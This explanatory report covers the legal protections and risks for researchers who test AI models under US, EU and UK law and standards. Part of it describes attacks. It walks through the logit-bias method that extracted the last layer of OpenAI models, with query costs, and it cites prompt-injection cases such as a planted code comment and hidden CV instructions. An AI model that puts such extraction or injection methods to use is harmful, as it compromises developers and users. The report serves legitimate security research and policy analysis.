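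None of the three areas is specifically about outside testers. The general framework calls for a process to receive and respond to vulnerability reports, which would help a researcher who has already found a vulnerability, but it doesn't entitle her to an account or protect her from a ban. NIST has closed the comment period and is reviewing the responses, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI).

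### Auditors in Illinois and under the White House Accord

Outside testers have a firmer legal role in Illinois, but only if a company hires them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the annual audit the biggest difference between the Illinois law and those in California and New York. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

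A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

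The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit checks whether the company met its own commitments, and it may reveal little about anything they don't cover. If a framework commits the company to testing 200 known jailbreaks, the auditor can confirm that it ran those tests without looking for other jailbreaks.

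The federal government has a voluntary version. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the name, it concerns advanced AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

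- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent board committee that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. In December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so they may hire auditors before agreeing on the standards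 those auditors will apply.

The accord could lead to more adversarial testing than the Illinois law because the accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether controls work as intended, which is hard to do for a jailbreak filter without attacking it. But each company chooses its auditor, and the accord gives outsiders no right to publish critical findings.

Illinois lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document requires comparable independent audits. The accord probably doesn't qualify, because it creates no legal requirement. A developer could still hire one auditor for both Illinois and the accord.

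### Can auditors replace uninvited researchers?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to a company's model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. An auditor could then find out whether the company had ignored a warning from its own safety team or used a dangerous model internally without releasing it. An academic couldn't discover either by testing a code assistant on her laptop.

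The proposal ranks audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. An annual audit could miss a flaw introduced by an update a week later.

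Uninvited researchers can start testing on the day of an update, examine things the company never thought to include, and dispute its assumptions. Wiz disputed Anthropic's threat model when Anthropic rejected Wiz's GhostApproval report on Claude Code as outside it. An auditor hired to check Anthropic's controls against that threat model might have agreed that they worked, whereas Wiz could publish its objection and let customers judge.

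Many important flaws also fall outside the Illinois audit because they couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe. An assistant that leaks one developer's private files causes that developer serious harm, but the harm is far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The same is true of a hiring tool that marks down applicants with foreign names. If companies stopped accepting outside research because they had passed an audit, there might be nobody responsible for finding these flaws.

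Auditors also differ from independent researchers in how they are paid. Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and rules against shopping for a favorable auditor. Independent researchers usually don't depend on the company for their income, although bounty hunters need it to accept their reports.

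Auditors and uninvited researchers therefore complement each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research as well as for auditing. An auditor with access to internal records could also check how a company treats outside researchers, including how many it suspended, how many it reinstated, and how long it took to answer their reports. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord specifically requires this, but a company could add it to the auditor's contract.

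## The US bill against copying AI models through their outputs

H.R. 8283, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the government punish foreigners directly for how they query American models, whereas state laws on frontier developers regulate companies and affect researchers only indirectly. The bill's sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from copying American models cheaply. But academics also copy parts of models to test how well companies protect them, and the bill has no exception for research.

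### Distillation and extraction

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company that wants a small model for tax questions might ask a large model 50,000 of them and train the small one to answer the same way. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, even though the company never sees the large model's weights. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

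Politicians often treat distillation and the extraction of a model's parameters as the same thing. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill, used the phrase "model extraction, or distillation" in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*.

Distilling a model and extracting its parameters both usually require a script that sends a great many queries, but the queries differ. Someone distilling a model wants long, good answers that demonstrate the abilities they hope to copy, while someone extracting parameters may not care what the model writes and may request one word at a time, along with the scores the model used to choose it. A company could tell the two apart by reading the queries, but might not be able to if it only counts them.

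Some academic work also needs distillation. Supporters of the bill argue that a copied model can lose the original's safeguards. A researcher could test this by training a small model on a commercial model's answers and checking which harmful requests the copy refuses, but this would be a small-scale version of the copying the bill is meant to stop.

### How researchers extracted part of OpenAI's models

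*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known extraction experiment. The experiment used OpenAI models available in January 2024 and exploited a basic feature of how language models choose words.

A model has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to produce one score per token, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

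Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and a hidden vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its matrix gives "cat" a score of *a*, "dog" a score of *b*, and "fish" a score of *a* + *b*. One prompt gives the scores (2, 1, 3) and another gives (1, 4, 5). The scores for any other prompt are a combination of these two lists. For instance, (5, 6, 11) is twice the first list plus the second. An attacker who plots the scores as points in three dimensions will find that they all lie on one plane. A plane has two dimensions, so the hidden vector must contain two numbers.

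The same reasoning applies to a real model. If the hidden vector has *h* numbers, the score lists span a space of at most *h* dimensions, however large the vocabulary. The attacker collects scores for random prompts until new lists stop adding dimensions. In matrix form, **Q** = **WH**, where each column of **Q** holds the scores for one prompt, **W** is the last layer and **H** holds the hidden vectors. The rank of **Q**, meaning its number of independent columns, can't exceed *h*. It equals *h* when **W** and **H** both have rank *h*, which is nearly always true given enough prompts.

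Computers round numbers, so real scores never fit such a space exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of **Q**, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. They first tested this on six open models of known size. For five, the result was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

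The calculation also recovers the matrix **W**, apart from the choice of coordinates. In the toy example, the attacker can't tell whether the model stores *a* and *b* or *a* and *a* + *b*, since a suitable matrix would turn either pair into the same scores.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of revealed the full list of scores. OpenAI's API showed log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens a bonus large enough to lift them into the top five alongside a reference token. If the bonus was 20 and a token came out 13 ahead of the reference, its real score was 7 below the reference's. They could recover the whole list by repeating this with four new tokens at a time.

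| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models.

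They also warned the providers of every service they knew to be vulnerable, including Google's, and of several that weren't. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the paper suggests is to stop users from combining the bonus with log probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

The attack did not come close to copying a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. But they showed that two harmless-looking settings could be used to extract a product's parameters, and that companies could fix this with little effort. Another team independently found the same flaw at about the same time, so an attacker could probably have found it too.

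The study also shows why query counts are a poor sign of theft. Finding the size of one GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries. By comparison, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had sent Claude some 16 million requests.

### What the bill counts as an attack

The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) uses the term "model extraction attack" for both kinds of copying. An attack means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorization, in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

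- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of service that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model

The last condition depends entirely on a breach of terms. The first can too, because it covers "contractual" access controls as well as technical ones. A company could therefore change what counts as an attack under federal law by rewriting its terms.

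Officials may infer a person's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of queries, their focus on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or an overlap with the development of another model. They need to infer it because a company secretly copying a competitor won't admit it. But careful academic experiments also involve many similar queries about one ability, often sent on a schedule.

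The bill doesn't treat training as an attack if it follows the model's terms or the owner has expressly permitted it. Its opening statement describes such authorized training as a legitimate research method. The bill has no separate protection for academic research or security testing, so the company that owns the model decides which research is legitimate.

The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that, in practice, companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems. A researcher who relied on that tolerance would still lack the permission the bill requires.

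### Who could face sanctions

The bill covers only foreign people and organizations. Its "countries of concern" are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. The government could add other countries from an existing export-control list. Anyone based in one of these countries is an "entity of concern", as is anyone working under the direction of an organization based there.

The term "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person, anywhere, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack on an American company's closed-source model. A laboratory in Zurich or Toronto could become an entity of concern through its research alone. The bill uses the term "United States person" to decide who is foreign but doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a foreign doctoral student at an American university counts as a foreign person.

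Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to assess who had carried out such attacks. It would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, which could name individuals as well as companies and could stay online for up to five years. The bill doesn't require officials to publish their evidence or hear from the people they name.

For attacks after the first assessment, a committee of federal agencies would vote on whether to add the attacker to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to those on it. The president could also block the attacker's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that the president's discretion over these sanctions gives the government leverage, because it can offer not to impose them if a laboratory stops its attacks.

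Being on the public list could be serious for an academic even without sanctions, because universities and funders would see it. Under blocking sanctions, an American university probably couldn't pay her or buy equipment for a joint project.

### Would the bill cover the Carlini study?

The study as it happened would fall outside the bill, whatever the researchers' nationality, because OpenAI authorized it.

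If the same team had worked without permission, whether its work counted as an attack under the bill would depend mostly on its purpose. The bill's opening statement includes weights and architectures among a model's capabilities, and the researchers recovered some of both. But they did so to expose a weakness and didn't use the results to train another model, so their work probably wouldn't meet the bill's definition of an attack. Officials could argue otherwise, since most of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, which competed with OpenAI and was developing its own models at the time.

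The bill doesn't apply to Americans, so an American team could not be put on the list, though OpenAI could still close the team's accounts or sue. The real study included researchers at ETH Zurich and at McGill University in Canada, as well as in industry, so the work might expose a foreign co-author to sanctions but not an American one.

A Swiss team would be at risk only if officials decided that it meant to build or improve a model. Officials would be unlikely to decide this about a study that stopped at the last layer and reported the flaw to OpenAI. The risk would be much greater if the team breached OpenAI's terms by training a small model on its answers to study its safeguards. That experiment would fit the definition even if the team never released the small model.

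The legal test would be the same for a Chinese team, because being based in China isn't itself an attack. But American companies restrict access from China, so the team would have more trouble getting permission, and if it used a proxy to reach the model, it would meet one of the bill's conditions. Officials might also be quicker to infer a commercial purpose, especially if the team's university worked with one of the companies they suspect.

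The bill would not apply to the academic who planted a comment in a repository, whatever country she is from, because her test does not involve copying a model.

### The sponsors' case and the proposed changes

Huizenga and his cosponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, see extraction as theft of intellectual property. Huizenga cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a reason to act. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that distillation helps China get around controls on AI chips, because a lab that copies an American model doesn't have to train its own from scratch.

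The sponsors reasonably argue that companies can't solve the problem alone. A company can close a fake account, but a foreign laboratory can buy another, and American courts have little power over people in Beijing. Just Security also expects the assessments to improve the evidence. In spring 2026, the public debate rested on accusations by the companies that said they were victims, and outsiders couldn't tell how much any Chinese laboratory depended on distillation.

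In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it first. She would define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Breaching a company's terms alone wouldn't be enough, because terms differ between companies, change often and prohibit much that poses little security risk. She would also require a public summary of the evidence against anyone on the list.

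Her definition would still cover the campaigns that worry the sponsors most, since those reportedly relied on false identities and proxy accounts. It would protect the Swiss team if the team used accounts in its own name. The main drawback is that a foreign company could openly buy access, break the terms and escape sanctions, though the American company would know whose account to close.

Fraud is an imperfect dividing line for research. The suspended researcher in Harley Geiger's copyright testimony might commit account fraud by opening a second account with new details. She would fall outside Maldonado's definition because she is testing for bias, not extracting the model's capabilities, but someone who used the same method to study distillation might fall within it.

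Maldonado therefore also proposes safe harbors for academic research, legitimate security testing and open-source development. Congress would have to write these carefully, because a commercial laboratory could have a cooperating university do its copying. Congress could require researchers to use their real names, limit what they copy, report flaws to the company and keep the copied model out of products. Carlini and colleagues met similar conditions, and most academics could too.

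### How far the bill has gone

Only a committee appears to have approved the bill. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House had passed it, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a committee vote of 43–0 on April 22, which sent the bill to the full House. Huxiu may have mistaken the committee vote for passage by the House. Maldonado, also writing in July, mentioned only the committee's approval, and on November 15 Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill.

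The committee adopted one amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which moves duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department but does not change the definition of an attack. Congress may add the bill to its annual defense legislation, which would still need the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

### What the government has done without the bill

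The day after the committee's vote, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum called NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, he also warned that copying lets them strip out security protocols. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, as The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* reports.

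Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them develop defenses and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum creates no new offense, so a researcher can't violate it.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The document describes billions of tokens taken across millions of requests. The agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique in AI research", but they object to its scale and to the use of proxies to get around restrictions.

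Their advice to companies could affect researchers sooner than the bill, and it could affect Americans too. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A doctoral student who buys a subscription for one experiment and runs her script all weekend could show both signs.

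Under this advice, a company that suspects distillation may limit the model's reasoning, vary its answers or send the account to a weaker model without telling the user. This could damage a study more than a ban would, because a banned researcher knows her experiment has stopped, while one whose account has secretly moved to a weaker model may publish false results about the stronger one. She can partly protect herself by repeating some queries from a second authorized account or asking the company to confirm which model answered. There is no public evidence yet of a study that went wrong this way, but such cases would be hard to notice because the company's measures are meant to be hidden.

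Sanctions on the six companies could also affect people who never copied a model. Hugging Face, for example, relied on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Researchers who use those models might face the same uncertainty, although nobody could take back copies they had already downloaded.

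In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder approach. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan argues that competitors can copy American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, while Whitesides wants to gain time to build safeguards.

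Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, explains that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing and collaboration that drive open-model research. NIST could use that definition to exclude small academic experiments and authorized security tests. The standards would be voluntary, so companies could still treat such work as an attack, but a researcher who lost her account could cite the government definition in her appeal.

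## European and British law and standards

No US state has adopted a safe harbor for people who test AI models. The European Union has something close to one, but it is part of a voluntary code and mainly protects evaluators chosen by AI companies. Britain has promised security researchers a legal defense against hacking charges, but only about 300 people could have used the version officials were discussing in May 2026.

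### Which duties of the EU AI Act apply now

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains two articles on adversarial attacks. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must protect these systems against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information.

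Only Article 55 applies so far. It is one of the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a new model under this timetable.

The EU has postponed Article 15 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. Lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards to follow before the duties began, and standards bodies are still writing those standards.

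The delay affects the recruiter whose model reads a CV with hidden instructions to approve the candidate, because the maker of the hiring tool won't need defenses against such attacks until December 2027. Code assistants usually aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 may never apply to the three the academic tested with her planted comment.

Neither article gives outside researchers a right to test anything. A company can satisfy Article 55 with its own staff or with testers it hires. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, but an academic can't require it to do so. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms. Researchers who want comparable access to an AI model have to rely on the code of practice.

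### What the code of practice offers evaluators

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. The safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This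 exception is generous because the signatory judges who is qualified.

After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to its written reasoning, if available. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, which ordinary customers never see. Researchers could use it to measure what a criminal could obtain if every classifier failed. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train their models on an evaluator's tests without permission, which keeps unpublished tests useful.

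Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators:

- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and collect as little as necessary and delete it if they come across any
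- don't intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure

The company can't use that procedure to block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, by comparison, researchers may publish only once Anthropic confirms in writing.

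The code doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing an evaluator's account is the obvious example. The promise would therefore include the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their public bounty rules.

### Who counts as an evaluator

The value of this promise depends on whether it covers people the company didn't choose. Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and being free from its control. An academic who jailbreaks Claude through an ordinary account fits that definition and could argue that the promise protects her. But the promise refers to "the" independent external evaluators, in a passage about people who have applied for access and received it. The more natural reading is that it covers only those people, so a researcher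 without approved access who relies on it risks losing her account.

The companies' own conduct points the same way. Ten months after the code appeared, Anthropic's bounty still excluded jailbreaks, although Anthropic had signed.

The access provisions are also limited to systemic risks. Every signatory to the code must assess four of these: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but they have more freedom to conclude that these aren't systemic. The chapter also regulates models, not the products around them. A researcher who found that Cursor ran commands from an unapproved settings file would get little help from the code, because the flaw is in the harness.

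Some of the code's safety measures could hinder adversarial research. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking, and the suggested methods include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. NIST's guidance in the United States could hinder research in the same way, but unlike the code, it contains no promise not to retaliate against researchers.

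### How the text changed, and who signed

Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the Code's three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The March draft had 16 commitments for the riskiest models, and the final version has 10. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) includes the principle that academics, civil society and other third parties should help collect evidence about risks, and the final rules on access put this into practice.

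The March draft also left out key performance indicators, measurable targets that outsiders could use to check whether a company had kept a commitment, and warned that the final version wouldn't contain any. Without them, a company that admits two evaluators and one that admits 50 could both claim to have admitted "an adequate number."

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta isn't listed. It announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation has signed either.

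If a signatory banned an evaluator in breach of the code, she couldn't simply sue under it, because she isn't a party to it. She could complain to the AI Office, whose enforcement role the July amendments expanded, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office could treat the ban as evidence that the company wasn't following the code it relied on to show compliance. A complaint could therefore put pressure on the company, but the process could take much longer than the time left in her project.

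### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty

The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Most of the CRA applies from December 2027, but its reporting duty began on September 11, 2026.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organizations supporting open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The company files one report on an online platform, which sends it to a designated national response team and to ENISA.

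If the maker of a code assistant learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours of learning this. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

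A flaw counts as actively exploited only if attackers have used it in a real attack, so routine bugs and flaws that the maker patched in time don't qualify, according to TechTarget. The law's preamble also excludes flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. The makers of the six assistants affected by GhostApproval would have had nothing to report under this rule, because nobody had found an attack that used it. Under guidance that the Commission published in July, the time limit for reporting can start with a customer complaint or a media report, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Researchers could presumably also trigger it by publishing a blog post showing that criminals were already using a flaw.

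### Does the duty reach a remote model?

A code assistant's desktop program is clearly a software product, but whether the model counts as part of that product is less clear, because the model runs on a server that the customer never receives. The CRA treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its development.

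Claude Code can't work without a model, and Anthropic makes both, so the model probably counts as part of the product. Cursor also offers Claude models, but its developer didn't design them, so it would have to report an exploited flaw in Cursor's approval box but might not have to report one in Claude itself. The law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, so CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot Chat on GitHub's site, might not have been reportable even if thieves had used it. These are inferences from the definition, which doesn't mention language models, and regulators may interpret it differently.

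The gap is smaller for the largest developers because the code of practice has its own reporting rules. Signatories must tell the AI Office within five days if their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### The objection to early reports

In October 2023, while the CRA was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected to its 24-hour reporting duty in an open letter. They warned that governments would accumulate reports of unpatched flaws, because few manufacturers can fix a flaw that quickly. Spies or criminals could steal the reports and exploit the flaws, and the governments' own intelligence services could exploit them too. The experts also feared that early reports would disrupt coordinated disclosure.

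Lawmakers kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but added safeguards. The national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries' teams for security reasons, including when coordinated disclosure is under way. In particularly sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only limited information. ENISA must also secure the reporting platform and protect what companies submit, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. These measures limit how many people learn of an exploitable flaw, but at least one government body still learns of it before most customers can protect themselves.

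The most important safeguard for researchers is the exclusion of good-faith findings, which means that a researcher's private report of a flaw doesn't by itself oblige the company to tell a government within a day. The argument over early reporting to governments extends well beyond this law.

### The ETSI baseline

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that spring, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both set out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to retirement.

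Under the principle on testing, developers must assess the security of models and systems before releasing them. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills. To comply with the standard, developers and organizations that run AI systems must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so that anyone who finds a vulnerability knows where to report it.

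The standard does not protect people who find vulnerabilities. A company could meet the requirement to publish a disclosure policy with one that forbids jailbreaks, reserves the right to sue and sets no date for publication. Developers who offer an API must also guard it against attacks, for example by limiting how quickly customers can query the model. Such limits could slow an academic's extraction experiment as much as an attempt to steal the model. A clause committing companies not to penalize good-faith reports would be a small addition to the standard, and a buyer who requires suppliers to follow the standard could add one to the contract.

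### The Computer Misuse Act

British law on hacking grew out of a case from the mid-1980s, when Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into BT's Prestel information service and opened the Duke of Edinburgh's messages. Prosecutors charged them with forgery because no better-suited charge was available, and the House of Lords upheld their acquittal. Parliament responded with the Computer Misuse Act 1990. *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) describes the Act's basic offense as making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized.

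The offense doesn't require damage, theft or a bad motive, and the attempt to get in doesn't have to succeed. For example, a court convicted the security practitioner Daniel Cuthbert after he tested a charity's donation page that he suspected was fake.

A jailbreak through the tester's own account is hard to fit into this offense, for much the same reasons as under the American CFAA. But under British law it matters whether the owner consented to the kind of access in question. A company whose terms forbid jailbreaks could argue that it never consented to such access, and *Van Buren*, the US ruling that narrowed the CFAA, doesn't bind British courts.

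Prosecutions of researchers seem to be rare, and the evidence of harm is mostly that researchers and companies are cautious. NCC Group, a British security company, told Raywood that its lawyers considered the risk of prosecution small, but that a publicly listed company couldn't knowingly break the law. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* adds that some British firms send sensitive research to countries with clearer laws. It also describes a researcher who admitted to a senior police officer to having entered a criminal's network. The officer told the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, though an insurer is unlikely to accept that as a guarantee.

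### The proposed defense for researchers

Campaigners have wanted a statutory defense for years. It would let an accused person avoid conviction by proving certain facts, such as that she was doing legitimate research. The police could still arrest her or take her computers, but prosecutors would have a reason to drop the case.

Members of Parliament and peers repeatedly proposed such a defense, or a review of the need for one, as amendments to other bills. Amendments were withdrawn in January 2025 and February 2026, according to *Latest News*, a chronology by the CyberUp Campaign, the group leading the effort. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering its own version of the defense. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, according to Computer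 Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

Days later, The Record described the plan, citing sources briefed on it. The defense would cover only scanning, which means checking internet-connected systems for signs of weakness. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they couldn't confirm that it was real. They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council and carry out the tests themselves. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the industry's workforce, hold that accreditation.

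The plan would be almost useless for research on AI models. Researchers can scan a server to learn which version of a program it runs, but they can't find a jailbreak without trying one. The rule on stopping fits even less well, because a single success reveals little about a model whose answers vary randomly. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which a researcher who stopped at her first success could never show. The Record's sources also didn't know whether a test by an AI agent would count as the researcher's personal work.

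The government worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. That concern is fair for conduct such as entering other people's networks, but limiting the defense by profession addresses it poorly, because accredited professionals can do harm and students can test carefully. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cybersecurity, told The Record that the plan would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Industry groups point out that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and haven't reported trouble convicting criminals. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal with the industry's help.

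The defense was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 3, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* still said that future measures would come through the National Security Bill. Martin (2026) reports in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that, after several delays, officials hoped to publish a separate cybersecurity plan on December 9.

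### Protection by designation

In Britain, testing whether an AI image generator can produce sexual images of children may create such an image, which is a serious crime whatever the tester's purpose. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to run these tests under strict conditions.

Designation suits this case because the material is so harmful that few people should handle it, and because testers know before they start that they are allowed to handle it. Designation would work badly for jailbreak testing in general, because useful findings come from people whom no minister would think to designate.

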